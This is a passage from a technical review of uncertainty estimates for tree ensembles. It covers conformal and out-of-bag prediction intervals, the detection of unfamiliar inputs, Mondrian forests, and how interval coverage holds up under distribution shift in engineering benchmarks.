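Without this correction, a comparison partly measures errors of scale that a user could easily remove. On the energy data, IBUG's uncorrected CRPS was 0.481, far worse than CBU's 0.207. Correction reduced IBUG's CRPS to 0.143 and CBU's to 0.196. The results across all data sets changed less. IBUG beat PGBM on 12 data sets and lost on six before correction, and won on 11 and lost on two after it. On NLL, IBUG beat CBU on eight data sets and lost on five before correction, but won on five and lost on six after it. Small leads in uncorrected comparisons are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

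The correction reduced CBU's calibration error by a median factor of more than three. Brophy and Lowd conclude that the corrected CBU tends to be both well calibrated and sharp. PGBM is sharp but less well calibrated, and NGBoost is well calibrated but not sharp. NGBoost had the largest average standard deviation of the four methods on 15 data sets. On the power plant data, for example, the average was 3.8 for NGBoost and 2.3 for CBU, while both had a calibration error of about 2 percentage points. NGBoost's distribution has to be wider to be calibrated partly because its mean is less accurate.

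Multiplying all the variances by one factor, or adding one constant to them, doesn't change their order, so it can't make them better at distinguishing easy inputs from hard ones. The resulting intervals still depend on the assumed shape of the distribution.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction builds intervals without a variance estimate or an assumed distribution shape. The user trains the model on one part of the data and computes its absolute errors on the rest. With 99 held-out errors and a 90% coverage target, the half-width of every interval is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 4, a prediction of 7 gets the interval from 3 to 11.

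This works because, if there are no ties, the unknown error on the new point is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked together with the 99 held-out errors. The probability that its rank is 90 or lower is therefore exactly 90%, and in that case it is no larger than the 90th smallest held-out error.

For n held-out points and a permitted miss rate α, the half-width is the error with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, when errors are ranked from smallest to largest. Gupta, Kuchibhotla and Ramdas (2019), in *Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods*, state that coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). This holds at any sample size and for any model, since a bad model gets wide intervals. But a finite 90% interval requires at least nine held-out points, because with eight the formula gives a rank of nine and the interval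 must be infinite.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out points and the new point is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but repeated measurements of the same object often are not.

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, show that the coverage of conformal intervals can depend on how the data are held out. They predicted the remaining life of simulated jet engines, each measured many times, and tested on engines the model had never seen. When they held out whole engines for the conformal step, 95% intervals contained 96% of outcomes. When they held out random measurements instead, coverage fell to 90%, and to 78% in the worst band of remaining life. The model had already seen other measurements from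 the same engines, so its errors on the held-out measurements were smaller than on new engines. These intervals were also 24% narrower, so they would have looked better to anyone who did not check coverage on new engines.

Even with exchangeable data, the 90% coverage is an average over possible held-out sets. With a single set of 99 points, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 999 points by about 1.

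The coverage is also an average over inputs. In Kanazawa's simulation, for example, a constant-width interval would contain too many outcomes in the low-noise half of the inputs and too few in the high-noise half. Gupta and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee the intended coverage at every input without assumptions about the data.

### Conformal intervals with varying width

The interval's width can depend on the input while the guarantee stays the same. One way to do this is to divide each held-out error by the model's predicted standard deviation before ranking. If the 90th smallest of the 99 ratios is 2.1, the interval at x is the prediction plus or minus 2.1σ(x). This is variance rescaling with a guarantee, and it works with the spread from a forest, NGBoost, IBUG or any other method.

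Conformalised quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced in 2019, starts from estimated lower and upper quantiles. Each held-out point's score is its distance from the nearer end of the interval between them, with a minus sign if the point lies inside. The method then moves both ends outwards by the score with the required rank. At x = 5, the three-tree quantile forest gave a 90% interval from 0 to 12. If the 90th smallest of 99 scores is 1.5, the corrected interval runs from −1.5 to 13.5. If it is −1, the original intervals were too wide, and the corrected one runs from 1 to 11.

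The correction is the same for every input, so it widens narrow and wide intervals by the same amount. If the quantile model doesn't capture a change in the noise, the corrected intervals won't reflect it either. The leaf-based correction in *LoBoost* varies between inputs. In simulations with 2,000 points, it brought coverage at individual inputs closer to the 90% target than constant-width intervals did.

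### Out-of-bag errors instead of a held-out set

Holding out data leaves less for training, which matters when there are only a few hundred points. A forest can avoid the split because each training point has an out-of-bag prediction from the trees trained without it. In 2014, Johansson and colleagues proposed ranking the out-of-bag errors and using them exactly like held-out errors, with intervals centred on the full forest's prediction. Rhodes and colleagues used such intervals as their constant-width baseline.

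Split conformal prediction's exact coverage guarantee does not hold for intervals built from out-of-bag errors. *Projected random forests and conformal prediction of circular data* (2024) explains that each out-of-bag error comes from a different part of the forest, whereas split conformal prediction computes all errors from one fixed model. The new prediction comes from another model, the full forest. Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that coverage approaches the intended level as the data set grows, but only under additional assumptions.

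Kim, Xu and Barber (2020), in *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap*, change the intervals to obtain a guarantee at any sample size. For each training point i, they predict at x using only the trees that missed point i, then subtract and add that point's out-of-bag error R_i. This gives n lower values and n upper values, and the interval is

$$\Big[\,q^-_{\alpha}\{\hat\mu_{-i}(x)-R_i\},\;\; q^+_{\alpha}\{\hat\mu_{-i}(x)+R_i\}\Big],$$

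where q⁺ is the value with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and q⁻ is the matching value counted from the top. With 99 training points and a 90% target, the interval runs from the 10th smallest lower value to the 90th smallest upper value.

The method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α, which is weaker than the guarantee for split conformal prediction. A nominal 90% interval is therefore guaranteed only 80% coverage. The method is based on the jackknife+, which retrains the model with each training point left out in turn and has the same guarantee. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) reports that coverage is generally expected to be near 1 − α in practice. The ordinary jackknife, which centres the interval on the full model's prediction, has no such guarantee without further assumptions.

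The theorem requires the number of trees to be random. In an imaginary forest grown on all n training points plus the new one, the number of trees not trained on the new point would vary by chance, and the proof holds only if the number of trees in the real forest varies in the same way. This condition matters little in practice, because a suitable random number averaging 500 would usually fall within about 36 of that average.

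The method needs no extra training, but each new input requires n different averages over the trees. Gupta and colleagues' QOOB combines it with quantile forests, and its intervals also vary in width with the input and have the 1 − 2α guarantee.

### Coverage and width on random splits

Lawal and colleagues tested 95% intervals on seven engineering data sets, with five random splits of each. Before any correction, average coverage was 81% for boosted quantile regression, 88% for NGBoost and 93% for quantile forests. Conformalised quantile regression used the same kind of boosted quantile model, trained on only 80% of the training rows, and reached 96%. Split conformal prediction also reached 96%, and no conformal method fell below 94.6% on any data set.

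Correct coverage did not clearly make the intervals better overall. Interval scores did not differ significantly between 11 methods, which also included neural networks and Gaussian processes. But the test used only seven data sets, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

Gupta and colleagues also measured width, using forests of 100 trees and a target coverage of 90%. They drew 100 random samples of 1,000 points from each of six data sets, with 768 points for training and calibration and 232 for testing. Their out-of-bag methods use a variant of Kim and colleagues' intervals that is never wider than the originals. The table gives average widths for four of the data sets and the range of coverage over all six.

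| Method | Guaranteed coverage | Measured coverage | Concrete | Protein | Superconductors | Blog comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 90% | 90% | 22.3 | 16.9 | 54.5 | 25.5 |
| Split, quantile-based | 90% | 90–91% | 21.5 | 14.2 | 39.6 | 12.2 |
| Out-of-bag | 80% | 90–91% | 18.7 | 16.4 | 49.3 | 24.8 |
| Out-of-bag, scaled by spread of trees | 80% | 91–93% | 18.7 | 14.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 |
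| Out-of-bag, quantile-based (QOOB) | 80% | 91–93% | 18.2 | 13.7 | 37.0 | 14.4 |

The out-of-bag methods' coverage exceeded the guaranteed level by at least 10 percentage points, although the theorem did not strictly apply because the researchers fixed the number of trees. On the concrete data, avoiding the split made the intervals 16% narrower, while letting the width vary made little difference. Varying the width made a much larger difference on the blog data, where quantile-based intervals were 52% narrower than constant-width ones with a split and 42% narrower without one, probably because the noise there varies much more between inputs.

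The comparison of average widths somewhat favours the quantile-based methods, because Gupta and colleagues chose the 20% and 80% quantiles as their starting point after these worked well on the same data sets. They do not report interval scores, which would be a better test than average width.

Quantile forests can also produce intervals that are too wide before correction. *RFpredInterval* (2021) compares 95% intervals from forests. For absolute humidity in an air quality data set, the uncorrected quantile forest had 99.2% coverage and an average width of 0.55. Out-of-bag intervals had 95.0% coverage and a width of 0.34, and split conformal intervals had the same coverage and a width of 0.40. On the abalone data, however, the quantile forest's intervals were narrower than both, at 8.0 compared with 8.9 and 9.0, and had higher coverage.

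### Weighted conformal prediction

If new inputs come from a different distribution, the held-out errors are no longer representative, and ordinary conformal intervals can lose coverage. Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to errors at inputs typical of the new data, using the weight w(x), the density of the new inputs at x divided by the density of the training inputs there.

The total weight includes the weight of the new point. That point's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The half-width is the smallest held-out error at which the cumulative weight reaches the target share of the total.

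Suppose there are 99 held-out errors, each with a weight of 1, and the target coverage is 90%. If the new input also has a weight of 1, the total weight is 100 and the half-width is the 90th smallest error, as before. If its weight is 10, the total is 109, and reaching 90% of that, or 98.1, requires the largest of the 99 errors. If its weight is 12, 90% of the total is 99.9, but the held-out errors add up to only 99. The interval is then infinite, which means that too few of the held-out errors are relevant to this input.

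Coverage is at least 1 − α on average over the new inputs if the weights are known exactly, the relation between input and outcome has not changed, and the training distribution covers every region where new inputs can occur. In practice, the user has to estimate the weights. Lawal and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish new inputs from training inputs and converted its probabilities into weights. This requires a batch of new inputs but not their outcomes.

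Small held-out sets can produce infinite intervals even without a shift. On random splits of the yacht data, weighted conformalised quantile regression gave infinite 95% intervals for 31% of the test points. With only about 31 held-out points, the interval became infinite whenever a new input's weight exceeded 1.6 times the average held-out weight. Lawal and colleagues treat such an interval as a refusal to predict, and recommend deciding in advance how to respond, such as by asking a person or taking a measurement.

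## Do the estimates flag unfamiliar inputs?

Weighted conformal prediction uses a separate classifier to detect inputs that differ from the training data. Many users expect the uncertainty estimate itself to be high wherever the model has little evidence. How well a tree ensemble's estimate does this depends on whether the input lies outside the range of the training data, in a gap within that range, or at a new combination of familiar values.

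### Beyond the training range

In the three-tree forest for the six points, every input beyond the last cut gets the same prediction and the same uncertainty as x = 6, however far away it is.

| | x = 5 | x = 6 | x = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest prediction | 7 | 9.67 | 9.67 |
| Variance between trees | 4.67 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| Total variance of the quantile forest | 13 | 8.56 | 8.56 |
| Variance of IBUG's three neighbours | 8 | 8 | 8 |

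Both forest variances are lower at x = 100 than at x = 5, so a rule that flags high variance would flag the familiar input, x = 5, first. IBUG's variance is the same at both. NGBoost, PGBM and the kernel-based intervals have the same limitation, because they also depend on x only through the leaves it falls into. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) contrasts this with linear regression, whose prediction interval widens with distance from the centre of the data.

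An ensemble of boosted models stops changing its predictions as inputs move beyond the edge of the data, because each of its members does. Malinin and colleagues observe that the members' behaviour at the edge continues outwards. The members therefore disagree by the same amount far beyond the edge as they do at it, so if they agree there, they agree everywhere beyond it.

### Gaps and new combinations

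Trees can disagree inside a gap in the training data, but often only in part of it. Suppose the training points at x = 1, 2 and 3 have outcome 0 and those at x = 11, 12 and 13 have outcome 10. A standard tree cuts halfway between the two points in its bootstrap sample that are nearest the gap on either side, so the cut falls between 6 and 8. Except for the 3% of trees whose samples miss one side entirely, all trees predict 0 at x = 5 and 10 at x = 9, and they disagree only near the middle. If the outcomes were the same on both sides, the trees would agree everywhere, however wide the gap.

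For new combinations of input values, how much the trees' predictions differ depends on how the algorithm chooses its splits. For example, a training set might have two inputs, a and b, and three equally common cases. The outcome is 0 when both inputs are low, 10 when only a is high and 20 when only b is high. No training point has both high. If each split can use only one randomly chosen input, some trees split on a first and predict 10 for the missing combination, while others split on b first and predict 20. If every split can use either input, nearly all trees split on b first, because that reduces the squared error more, and predict 20. Neither forest has data on the missing combination, but only the first has a large variance there.

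### Tests on artificial data

Malinin and colleagues used two categorical inputs, each with nine values, to test unseen combinations. Of the 81 combinations, those inside a heart-shaped region had no training points, and the others had 1,000 each. They trained an ensemble of ten SGLB models, which differ through noise added during training, and its knowledge uncertainty perfectly separated the empty region from the rest. A virtual ensemble, made of truncated versions of one model, also separated them perfectly, although its values were about a hundred times smaller.

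This is an easy case, since the models should disagree little outside the heart, where each combination has 1,000 points. Continuous inputs were harder. In a classification task with three classes arranged in a spiral, knowledge uncertainty was high in regions without data but also along the boundaries between classes. Malinin and colleagues suggest that each model places its cuts near a boundary slightly differently, so the models disagree there despite plentiful data. The virtual ensemble's estimates distinguished poorly between the unfamiliar regions and the boundaries.

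### Inputs borrowed from another data set

The same researchers used ten real regression data sets, with the ordinary test points as familiar inputs. They took an equal number of unfamiliar inputs from the song data, or from a data set of CT scans when the song data were the familiar ones. They rescaled the columns of the unfamiliar inputs using the mean and variance of the familiar training data, presumably so that a difference in units alone would not distinguish them.

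The table gives the AUROC in percent, which is the probability that the estimate is higher for a random unfamiliar input than for a random familiar one, so 50 is chance. "Total" and "knowledge" are the two kinds of uncertainty. The forest columns use the variance between the predictions of ten parts of one forest or of ten separate forests.

| Data set | Single SGLB model: total | SGLB ensemble: total | SGLB ensemble: knowledge | Virtual ensemble: knowledge | One forest in ten parts | Ten forests |
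|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 68 | 69 | 80 | 49 | 75 | 76 |
| Concrete | 80 | 81 | 92 | 56 | 80 | 80 |
| Energy | 69 | 89 | 100 | 32 | 100 | 100 |
| Robot arm (kin8nm) | 43 | 43 | 45 | 45 | 48 | 48 |
| Naval | 99 | 100 | 100 | 87 | – | – |
| Power plant | 47 | 49 | 73 | 57 | 66 | 65 |
| Protein | 84 | 91 | 99 | 94 | 91 | 92 |
| Wine | 56 | 56 | 72 | 49 | 74 | 74 |
| Yacht | 57 | 58 | 60 | 40 | 52 | 52 |
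| Song year | 58 | 60 | 57 | 52 | 74 | 74 |

The SGLB ensemble's knowledge uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs better than its total uncertainty on eight data sets, equally well on the naval data and worse only on the song data. This reverses the result for ranking errors, because noise in the outcomes doesn't indicate whether an input is familiar. On the power plant data, total uncertainty was at chance level and knowledge uncertainty scored 73.

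The single model predicts a mean and a variance much as NGBoost does, so its scores are the closest evidence on NGBoost. Its median score is 63, compared with about 77 for the ensemble's knowledge uncertainty. On the robot-arm data, however, every method scored between 43 and 48. The borrowed inputs there may have been hard for any tree model to distinguish from familiar ones.

Virtual ensembles scored below 50 on five data sets. On the energy data, the virtual ensemble gave the familiar input a higher uncertainty than the borrowed one in about two thirds of pairs. This fits the earlier suggestion that the spread between truncated versions partly measures incomplete training.

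Detection worked better in classification. The SGLB ensemble's knowledge uncertainty scored between 74 and 98 on eight data sets, and the virtual ensemble's scored between 67 and 93. Malinin and colleagues think that the categorical inputs in their classification data make the members of a virtual ensemble more diverse. Their test design may also have made detection easier. They drew each borrowed category uniformly at random, which would make rare categories and odd combinations far more common among the unfamiliar inputs than among the familiar ones.

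### What disagreement within a forest measures

The full SGLB ensemble beat the ten forests on five of the nine regression data sets where both have results, tied on one and lost on three. For anyone who wants to train only one model, the forest looks better for regression, since a single forest split into ten parts beat the virtual ensemble on eight of the nine. In classification, the SGLB ensemble beat the forests on seven of eight data sets, and the two single-model methods were about even.

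The variance between the parts of a forest, like the spread of its trees, comes from the randomness in how the trees are built, not from sampling variance. Because each part averages 100 trees, this variance is, on average, a hundredth of the variance between single trees. Ten separate forests trained on the same data differ only through the same randomness, which is why the last two columns are almost identical.

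Dividing every variance by 100 does not change the order of the inputs, so the forest columns are indirect evidence of how well the plain spread of the trees detects unfamiliar inputs. That spread might do slightly better because it uses 1,000 predictions instead of ten averages. But the absolute variance between forests depends on the number of trees in each forest. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), the disagreement between ten forests shrank steadily as each forest grew from one tree to 64, particularly at inputs between training points. A threshold chosen for forests of 100 trees would therefore miss most unfamiliar inputs if applied to forests of 1,000.

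### Weaknesses of the detection test

Inputs borrowed from another data set may be much easier to recognise than the unfamiliar inputs a model receives in use. The inputs in the energy data, for example, describe only a few building shapes, so almost any row of rescaled song features is a new combination. A sensor that drifts slowly or a customer slightly older than any in the training data would be a harder test. The borrowed inputs also have no outcomes for the task, so the experiment cannot show whether predictions were worse when uncertainty was high.

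An estimate with a good AUROC can still produce many false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose an estimate has an AUROC of 80 and is normally distributed with the same variance for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A threshold that flags 5% of familiar inputs would catch 32% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar, only about 6% of the alarms would be correct.

A deeper objection to using detection as a test of knowledge uncertainty is that the two depend on different quantities. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out that the best possible detector ranks each input x by the ratio of the density of unfamiliar inputs at x to the density of familiar ones. This ratio does not involve the outcomes. Knowledge uncertainty concerns the regret, which is how much the model's expected error exceeds that of the best possible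 prediction. With enough training data, the regret can become small even in a sparse region, but the density ratio stays the same.

To test whether this matters in practice, Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 methods by how well they detected unfamiliar images and by how well they identified regret. Many people had labelled each image, and their labels approximate the true distribution of outcomes. On one data set with about fifty labels per image, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones and 0.04 when they did not. Chance is unlikely to explain this weak agreement, because regret rankings from two training runs of the same methods had a correlation of 0.93. The two rankings agreed more closely when the task was to estimate apparent age from faces, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47.

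These methods were neural networks, so the figures may not carry over to trees. Other work also suggests that no single test shows which estimate is best. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) found that the usual entropy-based measure of knowledge uncertainty was best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, while a different measure was best for choosing which points to label next. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that gave a better trade-off between coverage and set size than several competitors but had slightly lower detection scores. For regression, *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (2021) warns that detection based on predictive uncertainty lacks a theoretical justification.

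There seem to be no published detection scores for IBUG or for the full distribution of a quantile forest. The closest evidence on quantile forests is OSGeo's *Comparing uncertainty quantification methods for Random Forest-based digital soil mapping*, a conference abstract about a random forest that predicts soil carbon in Estonia. It compares the forest's intervals with a separate measure of distance from the training data. In the preliminary results, intervals were often wider and less well calibrated far from the training data, but not in all soil types and land cover classes.

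### Mondrian forests

One remedy is to build trees whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh (2015), in *Mondrian Forests for Large-Scale Regression when Uncertainty Matters*, use trees in which each node has a box that just encloses its training points. The algorithm splits nodes without using the outcomes. It picks an input variable with probability proportional to the box's length along that variable, then cuts the box at a random point. Each split also has a random waiting time, which tends to be shorter for larger boxes.

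When a new input lies outside a node's box, it can branch off into a node of its own. Including it would enlarge the box by some length d, summed over the variables, and a split could fall in the added part. If the waiting time is Δ, this happens with probability

$$1-e^{-\Delta d}.$$

We rescale the inputs of the six points so that 1 becomes 0 and 6 becomes 1, and set Δ to 1, its average for the first split. An input of x = 7 then lies 0.2 outside the box and has an 18% chance of branching off at the top of the tree. An input of x = 100 lies 18.8 outside the box and is almost certain to branch off.

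An input that branches off gets a broader distribution based on the node above, or on a prior if it branches off at the top. The forest averages over these possibilities. Far from the data, the prediction returns to the prior mean, and the uncertainty rises to the prior's level and stays there. An input of x = 1,000 would therefore look no more uncertain than x = 100, but both would look far more uncertain than x = 5.

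Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared the Mondrian forest's variance with the spread of the trees' predictions in two other forests, using a task with two inputs and test points in regions without training data. The ordinary random forest had a low variance even in those regions. Extremely randomized trees, which choose their cut points at random, were less overconfident, but their variance rose unevenly. The Mondrian forest's variance was low among the training points and rose smoothly away from them. All three had similar squared errors. The comparison relies on plots of the variance and doesn't include an AUROC.

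Mondrian forests can be less accurate than ordinary forests because they choose splits without using the outcomes, and irrelevant inputs make this worse. When both were trained on 700,000 flights to predict delays, the Mondrian forest had a root-mean-square error of 26.6, compared with 24.1 for the ordinary forest. Its negative log-likelihood (NLL) was still better, at 4.89 compared with 5.06. With five million flights, where the relation between inputs and delays changed over time, the NLLs were almost equal.

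Flagging unexplored regions matters directly in a search for the maximum of an unknown function. After 200 evaluations of a standard test function with six inputs, a search guided by a Mondrian forest had reached 3.25 on average, close to the maximum of 3.32. An established search program based on ordinary forests had reached 2.98. The two programs also used different rules for choosing the next point, so the uncertainty estimates may not explain the whole difference.

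### Measuring distance separately

A check on the inputs alone can accompany any of the methods, without changing the model. Meyer and Pebesma developed one for environmental maps, where researchers often measure something at a few hundred places and predict it for a whole continent. They first standardise the inputs and multiply each by its importance in the model. The dissimilarity index of a new input is its distance to the nearest training point, divided by the average distance between training points:

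$$\mathrm{DI}(x)=\frac{\min_i d(x,x_i)}{\bar d}.$$

The "area of applicability" contains the inputs whose index is at or below a limit. Meyer and Pebesma set this limit at the 95% quantile of the training points' indices, each computed using only points from other cross-validation folds. With the six points and one fold per point, the average distance is 2.33 and every training point has an index of 1/2.33, or 0.43, so the limit is also 0.43. An input of x = 7 is just inside the area, x = 8 is outside, and x = 100 has an index of 40.

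They tested the rule with random forests on 972 simulated mapping tasks, each with 25 to 100 training points spread over Europe. The actual error matched the cross-validation error on average inside the area and was considerably larger outside it. In one task with 50 training points, the root-mean-square error was 0.07 inside and 0.38 outside, while the cross-validation estimate was 0.08. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the absolute error. The spread of the trees' predictions had a very different pattern on the map and did not match the errors.

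The simulation favoured a distance measure because the outcomes were an exact function of the inputs, so most errors came from missing data. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relation when the inputs predict the outcome poorly. They also note that a high index does not imply a large error, since the frozen prediction may be right by chance. Replacing an input with its logarithm can also greatly change the index, even though the forest's predictions stay the same.

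The limit also depends on how the cross-validation divides the data. In a second example, 500 training points lay in 50 tight clusters. Random folds gave an estimated error of 0.021 and a small area, while folds that kept each cluster together gave an estimated error of 0.039 and a much larger area. The actual errors inside the two areas were 0.024 and 0.043, so each estimate was roughly right for its own area.

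The software that computes the area can also report how many training points lie within the limit (*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, 2024). Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimation of local training data point densities* that this count is useful because the index is the same whether an input has one training point nearby or many at that distance. In their simulations with forests trained on 100 points, predictions were more accurate where the count was higher. They also found that cross-validation on randomly placed points gave an error of 0.05, while the actual error over the whole map was 0.10.

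## Do prediction intervals keep their coverage under distribution shift?

Keeping coverage under distribution shift is harder than flagging an unfamiliar input. An uncertainty estimate can flag the input just by being higher there than at familiar inputs, but a prediction interval must also be in the right place and widen by the right amount. For example, a straight line fitted to the six training points would reach about 18 at x = 10, while a curve that levels off after the last point would stay near 12. The training data are not enough to tell which is right. The three-tree quantile forest gives the same 90% interval, 6 to 12, at x = 10 as at x = 6, so if the rise continued, almost every outcome at x = 10 would fall outside it.

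### Changed inputs and changed relations

Coverage can fall even if only the mix of inputs changes, while their range and their relation to the outcome stay the same. In Kanazawa's simulation, the constant 80% interval would contain only 65% of outcomes if 90% of new inputs came from the high-noise half. Weighted conformal prediction can correct for such a change if the held-out data include enough inputs like the new ones.

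New inputs can also lie outside the training range, where there are no held-out errors to reweight. Any interval there depends on an assumption about how the target varies with the inputs beyond that range. Using a tree ensemble amounts to assuming that the target stops changing, because every input beyond the last split falls in the same leaves.

Sometimes the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. An ageing gas sensor, for example, may give the same reading at a higher concentration than before. The inputs still resemble the training data, so the change can be detected only from new outcomes, not with a distance measure or a classifier trained on the inputs.

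*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) found that the coverage of neural networks' prediction intervals fell as the shift grew. On one shifted data set, 90% intervals from a neural-network ensemble contained about 59% of outcomes.

### A benchmark with three degrees of shift

In October 2026, Lawal and colleagues published a comparison of 95% intervals from 12 methods on seven engineering data sets. Six of the methods use trees, four use neural networks and two use Gaussian processes. The study tests them first on random splits, then under a "soft" and a "hard" shift.

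The soft shift usually made high values of one variable, such as temperature, rare in the training data and common in the test data. A row one standard deviation below the average had an 82% chance of going into the training pool, compared with 18% for a row one standard deviation above it. Both the training and test data still covered the variable's full range.

The hard shift removed the overlap or changed the conditions altogether. The last column of the table shows how many times larger the typical prediction error became, as a median across the 11 methods that always return a finite interval.

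| Outcome | Training data | Test data under hard shift | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | Up to 28 days old | Older than 28 days | 3.6 |
| Heating load of buildings | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% | 5.6 |
| Power plant output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours | 1.4 |
| Water resistance of yachts | Lower speeds | Higher speeds | 70 |
| Wear of a ship's turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14 |
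| Remaining life of jet engines | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults | 1.4 |
| Carbon monoxide level from a sensor | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 | 2 |

The first five data sets test extrapolation. In the last two, the inputs largely overlap but their relation to the outcome changes.

Lawal and colleagues tuned every method using only data from the training side, as an engineer would have to before deployment. They repeated each experiment five times, with at most 3,000 training rows.

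### How the tree-based intervals performed

The table shows average coverage over the seven data sets. The three conformal methods also use LightGBM. "Worst group" is the coverage in the worst-covered part of each test set, such as a range of speeds or ages. Widths are fractions of the full range of outcomes, and the benchmark's summary gives them only for the hard shift.

| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width under hard shift |
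|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGBoost | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
| LightGBM quantiles | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Weighted conformalised quantile regression | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88%* | 0.36 |

*Only for test points with a finite interval, on the four data sets that had any.

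The soft shift reduced average coverage only moderately, but coverage in the worst groups was much lower. In the concrete, yacht and ship-turbine datasets, these groups were ranges of the shifted variable, so poor coverage there could easily affect the cases people need the model for.

The quantile forest maintained its coverage under the soft shift better than the other unweighted tree methods. Its average coverage fell by one percentage point, and coverage in its worst group was 87%. Split conformal intervals started with higher coverage, but it fell to 79% in the worst group because their width is constant and doesn't increase for harder inputs.

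Under the hard shift, the average coverage of the 11 methods without weighting ranged from 40% for NGBoost to 75% for a conformal Gaussian process. Average coverage was much lower under extrapolation (46%) than under the two changes of relation (81%).

The averages for trees hide near-total failures on two data sets. For all five tree methods that always return a finite interval, coverage was between 2% and 4% on the heating data and zero on the yacht data. The quantile forest's average of 55% therefore combines almost no coverage on these two data sets with about 77% on the other five.

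Conformal correction helped only a little, raising the coverage of LightGBM's quantile intervals under hard shift from 48% to 56% while their average width grew from 0.25 to 0.31. The correction can compensate for intervals that were too narrow on the training distribution, but the held-out errors don't show how much larger the errors will become outside it.

### Why accurate predictions came with poor coverage

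Split conformal prediction, NGBoost and the quantile forest had the lowest average errors under hard shift, between 0.180 and 0.186 of the outcome range. But their intervals contained only 48%, 40% and 55% of outcomes. A tree's prediction stays near the outcomes at the edge of the training data, which limits its error. Some neural networks extrapolated a trend incorrectly and had average errors of 0.36 to 0.39.

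Coverage depends on the size of the errors relative to the width of the intervals. Suppose the errors are normally distributed around zero and the 95% intervals initially have the right width. If the intervals do not widen, coverage falls to 84% when the errors grow 1.4-fold and to 41% when they grow 3.6-fold, as they typically did for concrete. The tree methods were comparatively accurate after the shift, but their errors still grew from about 0.05 to nearly 0.19.

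Coverage falls even further when all the errors are in the same direction. In one run on the heating data, the quantile forest and conformalised quantile regression predicted an average load of 22.8 kWh/m² for buildings with 40% glazing, the value they had learned for 25% glazing. The observed average was 25.4, so the predictions were about 10% too low on average. The data come from a simulator and probably contain little noise, so the intervals were narrow, and this error was enough to put them below almost every outcome.

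Across all pairs of method and data set, coverage fell more where the error grew more (rank correlation 0.74). A rise in errors on the first few labelled outcomes after deployment is therefore a useful warning that coverage may have fallen.

Tree-based methods had the best interval score on four of the seven data sets under hard shift, despite their poor coverage. The score penalises a miss in proportion to its distance from the interval, so it partly rewards accurate predictions. The quantile forest had the best average rank and NGBoost the worst, but, as on random splits, the differences were not significant (p = 0.63).

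Simply rescaling the interval widths might repair some methods if enough outcomes from the new conditions were available, though Lawal and colleagues did not test this. An ensemble of neural networks still gave wider intervals where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. The correlation was only 0.22 to 0.23 for the tree-based quantile methods and about zero for split conformal prediction. Rescaling could raise the average coverage of the tree-based and conformal methods, but their widths would still be a poor guide to which predictions to trust.

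### The price of wider intervals

Gaussian processes had the best coverage under hard shift among the methods that always return a finite interval, 70% without conformal correction and 75% with it. Their intervals widen away from the training data, but they were also the widest in the benchmark, averaging 0.56 and 0.67 of the outcome range.

How fast the Gaussian process's intervals widen depends on the kernel. With the default kernel, they covered every outcome for the ship's turbine but were twice as wide as the full range of outcomes. Tuning on the training data led to a different kernel, which reduced coverage to 80%, with intervals still 1.39 times the range. On the heating data, the same kind of change raised coverage from 8% to 48%.

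These opposite results fit the rest of the benchmark. Across the methods and data sets, improvements from tuning on the training side carried over to random splits and the soft shift (rank correlations of 0.33 and 0.40), but not to the hard shift (0.04), because tuning can't select for good behaviour in a region without data.

Gaussian processes also had the worst coverage on the air-quality data, at 71% and 72%. Their intervals widen when inputs are unlike the training data, but most of these inputs were similar to it. In one run tracked monthly, the Gaussian process covered 69% to 74% of outcomes from December to March, compared with 86% to 93% for conformalised quantile regression. Coverage had been at least 93% on held-out hours from before December, so testing on those hours did not reveal the problem.

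Weighted conformalised quantile regression avoids many misses by returning infinite intervals. It did so for 85% of test points on average under hard shift, and for 98% in the five extrapolation tests. Among points with finite intervals, coverage was 93% for the power plant, 97% for the jet engines and 95% for air quality, but only 67% for concrete, where about eight points per run had a finite interval. The results for the jet engines and air quality are encouraging, but coverage is not guaranteed there, because reweighting the inputs cannot correct for a change in the relation between inputs and target.

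Under the soft shift, where the guarantee can hold, the method still returned infinite intervals for 26% of the concrete points, 54% of the heating points and 76% of the yacht points. The cause was a shortage of relevant held-out data. Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size,

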